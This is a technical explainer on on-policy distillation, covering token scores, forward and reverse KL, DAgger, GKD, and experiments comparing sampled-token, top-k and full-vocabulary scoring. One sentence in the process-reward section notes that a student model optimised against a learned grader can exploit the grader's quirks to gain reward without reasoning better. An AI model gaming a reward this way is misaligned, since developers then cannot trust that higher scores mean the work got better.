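# On-policy distillation: training a language model on a teacher's log-probability for every token it writes

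## Feedback on answers, steps and tokens, and where distillation fits

On-policy distillation trains a language model on its own writing. One model, the student, answers a prompt. A second and usually stronger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment of that answer, and training shifts the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed. Developers use the method late in a model's training, mostly to give a small, cheap model some of the skill of a large one. It combines reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts, with knowledge distillation, where one model learns to reproduce another's predictions.

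### How a model writes, and what a log-probability is

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it takes the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far) and computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the prefix, and repeats the process.

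The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Multiplying thousands of small numbers is awkward, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gives it after a particular prefix. It is zero when the token is certain and falls as the token becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.61.

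A model can compute log-probabilities for text it did not write. A single pass through the network gives the probability the model would have assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. On-policy distillation depends on this because the teacher generates no text and only scores rollouts, which are responses sampled from the student during training.

### Three ways to mark a wrong sum

Suppose the prompt asks for 5 + 2 × 3 and the student writes "5 + 2 = 7. 7 × 3 = 21." The right answer is 11.

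An outcome reward gives the whole rollout a single score, here a zero. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a wrong answer of 21. The student learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. A rollout of ten thousand tokens would also get only one score. An outcome reward takes few resources to compute and measures what the developer cares about, but it can reward incorrect reasoning. A student that wrote "2 × 3 = 5, and 5 + 5 = 11" would get full marks. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes this fault in automatic grading.

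The obvious fix is to grade each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution to a grade-school problem. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained false information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. In our example, "5 + 2 = 7" is true, but it is the first mistake by the second criterion. The researchers then labelled every step before the first mistake correct and every step from there on incorrect. Lightman and colleagues collected similar labels on harder mathematics problems and also supervised a solution only up to its first incorrect step.

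People cannot mark every rollout in a training run, so both groups trained a process reward model, a second network that predicts the step labels. But *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a learned grader carries the biases of its training data, and that a student optimised directly against it can exploit its quirks to gain reward without reasoning any better.

On-policy distillation goes down to the single token. The token score is the teacher's log-probability of the token the student sampled, minus the student's own:

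$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the prefix before position $t$ (the prompt and the tokens written so far), and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities. A positive score means that the teacher favours the token more than the student does. The probabilities below are invented, but they have a realistic shape.

| Token the student wrote | Text just before it | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Token score |
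|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 5 + 2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 7 | 5 + 2 = | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 21 | 7 × 3 = | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

The penalty falls on the equals sign, where the student ended the addition before multiplying and the teacher would have continued with "× 3". The wrong answer is not penalised, because 7 × 3 does equal 21. Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real rollout. The question is about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the correct answer is zero because the ice melts. A small student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger model that solves the question correctly, gave low probability to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The final wrong answer was not penalised, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

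A token score measures agreement with the teacher, while an outcome reward measures success, so the two can conflict. A sound solution by a route the teacher rarely takes will receive negative scores along the way, and an error that the teacher would also have made can pass without any. Thinking Machines describes the signal as "unhackable", in the sense that close agreement always corresponds to behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view. That behaviour can still include mistakes, because the score doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

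### From one token to a whole distribution

A token score concerns only the token that the student happened to draw. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two models' full distributions after a prefix. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, and it comes in two directions. Write $c$ for the prefix and let $a$ run over the vocabulary:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a \mid c)}{\pi_S(a \mid c)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a \pi_S(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(a \mid c)}{\pi_T(a \mid c)}.$$

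Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the student gives too little weight to something the teacher would write. Reverse KL averages over the student's probabilities instead, so it is large when the student gives weight to tokens the teacher would avoid.

For example, suppose only two tokens can follow "5 + 2". The student gives the equals sign a probability of 0.60 and the multiplication sign 0.40, while the teacher gives them 0.03 and 0.97. Forward KL is 0.97 × 0.89 − 0.03 × 3.00, or about 0.77. Reverse KL is 0.60 × 3.00 − 0.40 × 0.89, or about 1.44. Reverse KL is nearly twice as large because the student puts most of its probability on the equals sign, to which the teacher gives only 0.03.

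Reverse KL is also the average token score with its sign flipped, as long as the student does the sampling. In this example the student draws the equals sign 60% of the time and scores −3.00, and draws the multiplication sign 40% of the time and scores +0.89. The average score is −1.44, so the reverse KL is 1.44. A developer can therefore estimate reverse KL even when the teacher's log-probability is available only for the sampled tokens.

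### Why the student needs its own mistakes

Early work on distillation was not concerned with who writes the text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, crediting an earlier version to Rich Caruana and his collaborators, and applied it to image and speech classifiers. An ordinary label identifies only the correct class, while a trained teacher's probabilities also show which wrong classes are nearly right. For example, a teacher is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Training a student on these probabilities, called "soft targets", passes on part of how the teacher generalises.

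*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applied distillation to machine translation, where the output is a sequence. In the word-level version, the student learns to match the teacher's distribution at each position of a reference translation. The sequence-level version needs only text from the teacher, which translates the training set. The student then trains on those translations as ordinary data.

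Both versions are off-policy distillation, meaning that the student trains only on prefixes it didn't write. In use, the student continues from its own tokens, which can produce prefixes unlike any in the training text. A student trained on "2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11" has had no practice continuing from "5 + 2 = 7". *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) calls this problem by its usual name, exposure bias. Richer targets don't fix it, because even the teacher's full distribution at every position of a correct solution doesn't show the student how to continue after a mistake.

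The problem first appeared in robotics, in imitation learning, where a program learns to drive or play by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the learner can do than the expert. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert at a rate $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encounters, then acts alone for $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, because an early mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more mistakes. With one error per thousand decisions and a hundred steps, this bound is 10. If the learner instead keeps its error rate at $\epsilon$ in the situations it encounters itself, the extra penalty is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can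 add to the remaining penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For $u = 1$, the bound in the same example is 0.1.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), aims at that second kind of learner. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert acts, and the learner trains on the record of what the expert did.
2. The learner acts, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
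3. The new labels join all the earlier ones, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the procedure returns to step 2.

In step 2 the learner makes all the decisions and the expert only gives feedback. A more general form lets the expert make some of the decisions in the early rounds, when the learner would otherwise spend its time in situations a better learner would never reach.

The guarantee depends on $u$ staying small, which requires that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. In the worst case, $u$ grows with $T$ and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The same condition applies to language models. In our sum, suppose the student has written "5 + 2 = 7." If the teacher gives high probability to going back to multiply first, the student can learn to recover. If the teacher instead gives high probability to carrying on to 21, as a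 fluent language model may well do, the student learns to do the same.

### From DAgger to Qwen3 and Thinking Machines

A teacher model is a convenient expert because it can label any prefix at any time and gives a full distribution over next tokens, where a human driver would give one action. On this basis, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, applied DAgger to text generators, with the teacher correcting the student's output at each time step. Their version of the recovery condition is that the teacher must offer better next tokens than the student does on the student's own prefixes.

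Two papers gave the method roughly its present form. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats distillation as imitation learning with an interactive expert. Its framework, GKD, can vary both the share of training text that the student writes and the divergence that training minimises. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) minimises reverse KL over whole responses with policy gradients, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. GKD resembles supervised learning on unusual data, while MiniLLM resembles reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) gives the supervised view a formal basis. It shows that minimising forward KL on prefixes the student wrote, while keeping the data from earlier rounds, is the same problem DAgger solves at each round, with soft teacher distributions in place of single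 expert actions.

Developers then used the method to train widely used models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes two training phases for the six smaller models. They first train on text that larger Qwen3 models wrote. They then write their own responses, and training aligns their logits with those of a large teacher. Much like DAgger's opening round, the first phase makes the student good enough for feedback on its own attempts to be useful. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses the same two phases for models that also take images.

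The Qwen3 result inspired Thinking Machines, which names DAgger, GKD, MiniLLM and the step-grading work of Lightman and colleagues as forerunners. Its post presents the method as a small change to existing reinforcement-learning code, replacing the reward with the token score. By September 2026, *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) described reverse KL at every position of the student's own rollouts as the default objective.

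*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses "on-policy" only for prefixes that the *current* student wrote. A rollout from an earlier version of the student is no longer on-policy, even if the teacher scores it again, because the text still comes from the earlier version. By that standard DAgger is only partly on-policy, since it keeps training on data from all its earlier learners.

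## How one training step works

A training step turns a batch of prompts into one small change in the student's weights. It has four stages:

1. The student writes a rollout for each prompt, and the sampling software records the log-probability of every token it draws.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the rollout in one forward pass and returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens.
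3. The training code subtracts the student's log-probabilities from the teacher's, which leaves one token score per position.
4. An optimiser changes the student's weights so that tokens with positive scores become more likely after the same prefixes and tokens with negative scores become less likely.

The updated student then writes new rollouts for the next batch.

After the student writes a rollout one token at a time, the teacher scores all the positions at once. Helwig's *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)* describes how this works in verl, a software library for training language models. The teacher runs on an ordinary inference server, which takes the prompt and the rollout together as input and generates a single dummy token. Thinking Machines points out that the teacher can also score an unfinished rollout, whereas an outcome reward requires an answer.

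One step produces many scores. In *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026), the first batch of 64 prompts came to about 55,000 tokens, each with its own score.

### The GKD algorithm

Training code can also compare the two models' whole distributions at each position instead of using only the sampled tokens. GKD, the framework of Agarwal and colleagues, works this way and leaves two choices to the developer: the student-data fraction $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, and the divergence $D$. Each step runs as follows:

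1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is at most $\lambda$, take a batch of prompts and have the student write the responses. Otherwise, take prompts with ready-made responses from a fixed dataset, which can hold reference answers or text from the teacher.
3. Compute $D$ between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions at every position, average over each response, and take a gradient step that lowers the average for the batch.

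In expectation, the algorithm minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dataset}}\big[\bar D(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big[\bar D(x,y)\big],$$

where $\bar D(x,y)$ is the average divergence over the positions of response $y$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives off-policy distillation and $\lambda = 1$ gives pure on-policy distillation. For $D$, Agarwal and colleagues tried forward KL, reverse KL and the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with a weighted average of the two and stays finite even where they have no likely tokens in common. The choice affects both quality and diversity, as the next section explains.

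GKD treats a rollout as fixed text once the student has written it. Changing the weights alters both the student's predictions after the existing prefixes and which prefixes the student will reach in future, but GKD's gradient accounts for only the first effect. Agarwal and colleagues chose this because it makes training stable and saves computation.

Their experiments date from 2023 and used Google's T5 language models, which are tiny by current standards. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. Averaged over the three student sizes, on-policy training improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarising news articles, 1.7 times as much on English-to-German translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school mathematics. The smallest student, trained on-policy with only 5% of the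 summarisation prompts and no reference summaries, outperformed one trained off-policy on the full dataset with references. On mathematics, results generally improved as the share of student-written text rose beyond a quarter.

These ratios compare gains, and some of the gains were small. On translation, the smallest student started at 25.58 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to reference translations, which was only 2.4 points below the teacher's 28. The responses were also much shorter than the reasoning rollouts developers now train on, which run to thousands of tokens. The results are good evidence that a student benefits from feedback on its own prefixes, but they don't show how reliable a teacher's scores are late in a long response.

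### The token score as an advantage

Thinking Machines starts from reinforcement-learning code. The standard update there is a policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by a number, the advantage. Its sign decides whether the token becomes more or less likely, and its size decides by how much. With an outcome reward, the tokens of a rollout typically share one advantage. Thinking Machines gives each token its own by putting the token score $r_t$ in that place:

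$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. Much reinforcement-learning code already computes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. In that case, the developer can simply substitute the teacher for the reference.

The code must treat $r_t$ as a constant. If it differentiated $r_t$ directly, the teacher's log-probability would drop out, because it doesn't depend on the student's weights. Only the gradient of the student's own log-probability would remain, and that averages to zero over the student's samples. Helwig documents that verl stops with an error if a user configures it to differentiate $r_t$ directly.

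The student may change slightly between writing a rollout and being updated on it. To correct for this, the loss weights each token by the ratio of its current probability under the student to its probability when it was sampled. This correction is known in reinforcement learning as importance sampling. verl also clips the ratio to limit how far one batch can move the student.

Thinking Machines' version makes the same simplification as GKD by ignoring a token's effect on later scores. In reinforcement-learning terms, the discount factor is zero, so each token's advantage depends only on its own score. A factor of one would add all later scores in the rollout to each token's advantage, so a token that led to poor scores 500 tokens later would be penalized for them. That would give the correct gradient for the reverse KL between whole responses, but it can also increase the gradient's variance.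 In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that for a response of $T$ tokens, the worst-case bound on this variance grows as $T^4$ with later scores included and as $T^2$ without them. In their toy experiment, the variance generally rose with the weight on later scores, and at full weight the trained policy drifted instead of moving consistently toward its target. Thinking Machines also tried discount factors above zero and saw no improvement.

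### One position in numbers

Suppose the student is working on 5 + 2 × 3 and has written "First,". Only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Token score | Student's probability × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −1.075 |
| multiply | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 | +0.294 |
| write | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to −0.78, so the reverse KL at this position is 0.78. A real rollout contains only one of the three tokens, and that token's score with its sign flipped is an estimate of the reverse KL. The estimate is 1.79 for "add", −0.98 for "multiply" and 0 for "write". The student draws these tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the estimates average 0.78 and the method is unbiased. A single estimate is noisy, though, and can be negative, while a KL divergence can't. The standard deviation is 1.27, well above the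 KL itself, and averaging a hundred independent draws would reduce it to 0.13.

The effect on the student is easiest to see in the logits. Raising the log-probability of one token pushes its own logit up and pushes every logit down in proportion to the student's probabilities. Multiplying by the token score gives the direction of the update for each possible draw:

| Token drawn | How often | Push on "add" | Push on "multiply" | Push on "write" |
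|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 60% | −0.72 | +0.54 | +0.18 |
| multiply | 30% | −0.59 | +0.69 | −0.10 |
| write | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.61 | +0.53 | +0.08 |

When the student draws "add", the update lowers "add" and raises the other two tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities, regardless of which one the teacher prefers. When the student draws "write", nothing changes, although the student still favours the wrong operation. Using the teacher's full distribution would give the bottom row whichever token the student drew.

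### The frying pan, token by token

The same arithmetic applies to real text in the frying-pan rollout, where the student treats a problem about melting ice cubes as a plain calculation. The student is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher is a Qwen3 model with 235 billion.

Thinking Machines compares the heavily penalised tokens, which start the misleading phrases, to "forking tokens", where a chain of reasoning can branch towards different solutions. Once the student has started the calculation, the teacher also predicts tokens that continue it, so the wrong final answer receives no penalty.

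The update therefore makes the student less likely to start the calculation, but just as likely to finish one it has started. That is enough here because the opening phrases receive their own penalty. If the teacher had accepted them too, the wrong answer at the end would not have corrected them, since later scores don't affect the updates for earlier tokens. Thinking Machines chose this rollout as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often large penalties fall on the real mistake. A later section covers how many of the other positions teach the student anything.

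### One number, k numbers or the whole vocabulary

On-policy distillation gives feedback at every position, but a token score contains the teacher's probability for only one of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary. The feedback at each position commonly covers one token (sampled-token scoring), $k$ likely tokens (top-k scoring), or the entire vocabulary (full-vocabulary scoring).

Full-vocabulary scoring removes the sampling noise at each position but takes a lot of memory. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the teacher's distributions contain 1.5 billion numbers, which take up 3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sampled-token scoring needs only 10,000 numbers, one per token. *OPRD* (2026) considers full-vocabulary scoring infeasible for long rollouts with modern vocabularies.

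Top-k scoring works because a few tokens usually hold nearly all the probability. The usual procedure keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, rescales each model's probabilities for them to sum to one, and computes the KL divergence over those tokens alone. The result is approximate, and in the example above, keeping only "add" and "multiply" gives a reverse KL of 0.87 instead of the true 0.78. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) skips the rescaling and treats all the remaining tokens as a single extra token with their combined probability.

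The list can hold the student's most probable tokens or the teacher's, and the available software often determines which. Helwig explains that current inference servers return log-probabilities for the sampled token and the teacher's top $k$, but not for an arbitrary list of tokens. verl therefore offers forward KL over the teacher's top tokens but not reverse KL over the student's.

### Does a wider view of the teacher help?

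The comparison most favourable to sampled-token scoring comes from Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics with sampled-token scoring and with top-k scoring for $k$ = 1, 4, 16 and 64, keeping everything else the same. Sampled-token scoring performed about as well as top-k scoring on the average of three competition benchmarks. Raising $k$ above 4 barely improved performance, although the runs with 16 and 64 were smoother. Only top-1 was clearly worse, and the size of its gradients spiked sharply.

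Top-1 fails even though it uses one token per position, as sampled-token scoring does. The two methods select that token differently. Sampling sometimes draws "add" and sometimes "multiply", so over many rollouts the student gets feedback on all its likely choices. Top-1 always takes the student's most likely token. At the position above, it would score "add" every time and never "multiply", until a small change in the student made "multiply" more likely and the feedback jumped. Li and colleagues attribute the instability to this biased selection.

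However, their teacher was unusually similar to the student. It was the same 1.5-billion-parameter model after further reinforcement learning. When two models rarely disagree strongly, token scores stay small and a wider view has less noise to remove. Other comparisons used less similar pairs. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that fix faults in real software by reading files and running commands. The table shows its results beside two comparisons on mathematics. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved, averaged over several benchmarks in the case of mathematics.

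| Comparison | Student before training | Sampled token | Top-k | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B | 20.6 | 29.8 | 30.2 | 33.0 |
| Oh and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 28.4 | 42.9 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Oh and colleagues, Olmo-3 7B | 20.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 28.2 | 36.4 | 41.7 | – |
| He and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.5 | – |
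| He and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 35.9 | 37.9 | 39.4 | – |
| He and colleagues, SWE-bench Multilingual | 43.0 | 45.2 | 45.8 | – |

Oh and colleagues found that training on the full vocabulary beat training on the sampled token by 2 to 3 points, while using the top 20 tokens gained almost nothing. Full-vocabulary and sampled-token training have the same update on average, so the difference should come from noise. Oh and colleagues tested this by keeping the sampled-token update but reducing its noise. They subtracted the average score at each position, which is the negative of the reverse KL, from the sampled token's score. In the example above, "add" would then have an advantage of −1.01 instead of −1.79. The subtraction doesn't change the average update, because it is the same whichever token the student draws. With it, sampled-token training reached 33.1, 45.4 and 32.9 on the three pairs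 in the table, matching or beating full-vocabulary training. An average over only the top five tokens worked about as well.

The subtraction reduces variance on average over a training run, but not in every case. In the three-token example, it would raise the variance of the logit pushes from 0.10 to 0.38, because it puts more weight on the rarer draws, which move the logits furthest. Over whole training runs, Oh and colleagues measured a reduction of 45 to 74%. The subtraction helped considerably when the teacher and student were very different. When they distilled a 14-billion-parameter teacher into a 0.6-billion-parameter student, plain sampled-token training lowered the student's average score from 12.3 to 11.6, while training with the subtraction raised it to 13.8. Their largest models had 14 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit at larger scales is unknown.

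Fu and colleagues make the strongest case for using more than one token at each position. They argue that single-token updates are brittle, partly because most sampled tokens get negative scores, so the few with positive scores dominate training. Their method, which uses the teacher's top tokens, beat sampled-token training by 5.3 points on mathematics. When they alternated training between mathematics and a household-task game, it scored 6.9 points higher on mathematics (41.7 against 34.8).

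Much of the 5.3-point gain can be explained by certain special tokens that the two models handle differently. When Fu and colleagues ignored these tokens in sampled-token training, the average rose from 36.4 to 40.7 with no other change. Most of that improvement came from one benchmark of 30 problems, where the student solved eight instead of three, so neither figure is very reliable. The new method also restricted the student's sampling to its more probable tokens. In a separate test on the same benchmark, scored over 32 attempts per problem, training on the teacher's top tokens without this restriction did worse than sampled-token training, at 17.7% against 20.4%. It did slightly better only when both methods used the restriction, at 23.6% against 21.6%.

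Neither method was consistently better on the coding benchmarks in the table. Top-k scoring, with the student's 128 most likely tokens, did better on two benchmarks and sampled-token scoring did better on the third, with no gap larger than 1.5 points. He and colleagues also tried lists of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and found no consistent benefit. Late in training, the student's top four tokens held 98.4% of the teacher's probability, so a longer list could add little.

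At each position, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) draws an extra token, separate from the rollout, and uses it only for the loss. This token comes from the student for reverse KL and from the teacher for forward KL. Training on this one token per position reproduced the patterns of full-vocabulary training. However, *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) warns that the noisy one-token signal can make a student's output less varied, and *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses top-k scoring throughout because it has lower variance.

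### When a short list makes training worse

He and colleagues distilled GLM-5.2 into GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, using both scoring methods. The student improved on all three coding benchmarks with sampled-token scoring, but fell into severe repetition with top-k scoring, even as its training loss decreased.

They trace a possible cause to their code, which rescales the student's probabilities where they act as weights in the sum but leaves both models' original probabilities inside the logarithm. Suppose the student and the teacher agree perfectly, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the list holds the top two tokens. The update should be zero, but their loss pushes the first two logits down by 0.07 and 0.03 and the third up by 0.10, because the loss falls when probability leaves the list. The loss doesn't score tokens outside the list individually, so it can't distinguish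 a sensible one from a bad one. He and colleagues call this "support escape".

This mechanism is mathematically sound, but its role in the collapse remains a hypothesis. The Qwen student improved when trained with the same loss. He and colleagues suggest that GLM was affected more because it more often produced tokens to which its teacher gave much lower probability. Rescaling both models' probabilities everywhere removes the outward push. Fu and colleagues do this, and they saw rapid collapse when they switched the rescaling off. The single bucket in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* should also prevent the push, since probability that leaves the list still counts in the loss. The push grows as the list gets shorter, so it may also have contributed to the failure of top-1 training, if Li and colleagues used the same form of loss.

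### Access to log-probabilities and a shared tokenizer

All these versions need the teacher's log-probabilities for text that the student wrote. A developer who runs an open model as the teacher can get them directly. A teacher behind a service that returns only text can still generate training examples for off-policy distillation, but it can't provide the log-probabilities.

The two models should also share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. verl requires this, and Helwig recommends choosing both models from the same family, such as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. Without a shared tokenizer, a low score can reflect how the text is split instead of how good the reasoning is. In an example from Fu and colleagues, one model splits the tag that opens its reasoning into an opening bracket, a word and a closing bracket, while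 the other combines the opening bracket and the word's first letters into one token. The second model then gives the lone bracket a low probability, although both models mean the same thing. Choosing models from the same family doesn't rule this problem out. Fu and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of the student as the teacher and still had to mask some special tokens.

Developers can use a teacher whose tokenizer differs from the student's, with some loss of precision. He and colleagues retokenized each saved rollout with the teacher's tokenizer and compared the models directly wherever a token covered the same characters in both versions. Where the boundaries differed, they merged neighbouring tokens and averaged their log-probabilities. With this method, a DeepSeek teacher raised GLM-4.5-Air's scores on the three coding benchmarks by 2.6, 3.9 and 4.6 points. Under the same procedure,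 GLM-5.2, which shares the student's tokenizer, raised them by 0.5, 1.7 and 3.0 points. Because the teachers also differ in other ways, the comparison can't isolate the loss from mismatched tokens, but the mismatch didn't prevent the student from learning.

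## What the loss asks the student to match

A developer who has the teacher's log-probabilities must still make two decisions about what it means for the student to agree with the teacher. The first is the divergence, which sets how heavily each kind of disagreement counts after a given prefix. The second is the horizon, which sets whether each token is scored only on how well the two models agree at that token, or also on how well they agree on everything the student writes after it. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) analyse both decisions mathematically in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* and test the results on language models.

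If the student could match the teacher exactly, doing so would minimize all of these losses. But each loss changes the student differently along the way, and training usually stops well before the two match, so what the student has learned by then depends on the loss.

### Covering the teacher or settling on part of it

The usual advice on choosing a divergence concerns students too small to match the teacher. Gu and colleagues illustrated it in the MiniLLM paper by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Minimising forward KL spread the curve over all the peaks and the gaps between them, where the original had almost no probability. Minimising reverse KL placed the curve on one major peak and left the others uncovered. In text, the gaps correspond to responses that the teacher would hardly ever write, and Gu and colleagues blame them for low-quality output from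 small students. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the standard names for the two behaviours, mode-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the consequences in 2023 on news summaries, with their smallest T5 student. Between the two KL directions they placed the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_\beta = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,m) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \beta\,\pi_T + (1-\beta)\,\pi_S,$$

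where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ averages $\log(p/q)$ over $p$. Its gradients resemble those of forward KL when $\beta$ is near 0 and those of reverse KL when $\beta$ is near 1. Moving from forward towards reverse KL made the student's samples more alike. It often made them better too, at least when the student sampled from its unmodified probabilities. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, the differences in quality shrank and diversity fell. With the temperature at zero, so that the student always took its likeliest token, the choice of divergence hardly affected quality.

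The ranking changed on other tasks. Versions of Jensen–Shannon divergence beat both KL directions on translation, forward KL did well on grade-school mathematics, and reverse KL was much better than forward KL for training a model to follow general instructions. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best divergence depends on the task.

Gu and colleagues reported that reverse KL barely reduced the diversity of the student's output. In their test, 99.0% of the four-word sequences in that output were distinct, against 99.5% for a student trained on ordinary data. That figure measures how varied the wording is, but doesn't show whether the student would give different answers if asked the same question twice. Gu and colleagues argue that one correct answer is enough for many uses. But *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) warns that reverse KL can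 concentrate too much probability on a few of the teacher's options, especially where the teacher is uncertain.

Strauss and colleagues accept that this picture roughly describes where a student ends up if it can't match the teacher. They object that it doesn't explain which tokens the student learns first or how long it takes to learn them.

### A token the student almost never writes

Each loss acts on the student through its gradient. Call the push on a token the amount by which one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1, would raise that token's logit. After a given prefix, the pushes on token $v$ are

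$$\text{forward KL: }\; \pi_T(v)-\pi_S(v), \qquad \text{reverse KL: }\; \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} + D_R\right],$$

where $D_R$ is the value of the reverse KL at that prefix. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* derives both from the softmax function. Forward KL contains the student's probabilities only inside a logarithm, and a small rise in a rare token's logit raises its log-probability by nearly the same amount. Reverse KL also uses the student's probabilities as the weights of its average. That brings in the derivative of the probability itself, which is tiny for a rare token, and this is why $\pi_S(v)$ stands in front of the bracket.

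Suppose only two tokens can follow. The student gives one of them a probability of 0.001, and the teacher gives it 0.5. Forward KL pushes its logit up by 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499. Under reverse KL, the term in brackets is 6.21 + 0.69 = 6.90, but multiplying it by the student's probability of 0.001 reduces the push to 0.007. The forward push is about 70 times as strong, and the ratio grows as the student's probability falls. In the table, the teacher's probability stays at 0.5.

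| Student's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon (β = 0.5) | Half forward, half reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.198 | 0.061 | 0.299 |
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.045 | 0.017 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.253 |
| 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.250 |

Jensen–Shannon does worse here than reverse KL, even though it looks like a compromise between the two KL directions. Its push has the same form as reverse KL's, with the blend $m$ in place of the teacher, so it is still multiplied by the student's probability. Setting $\beta$ close to the forward end doesn't fix this. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push on the 0.001 token is 0.0036, or 0.036 after rescaling to the size of forward KL. Adding the two KL losses works much better, because the sum keeps half of the forward push however rare the token is.

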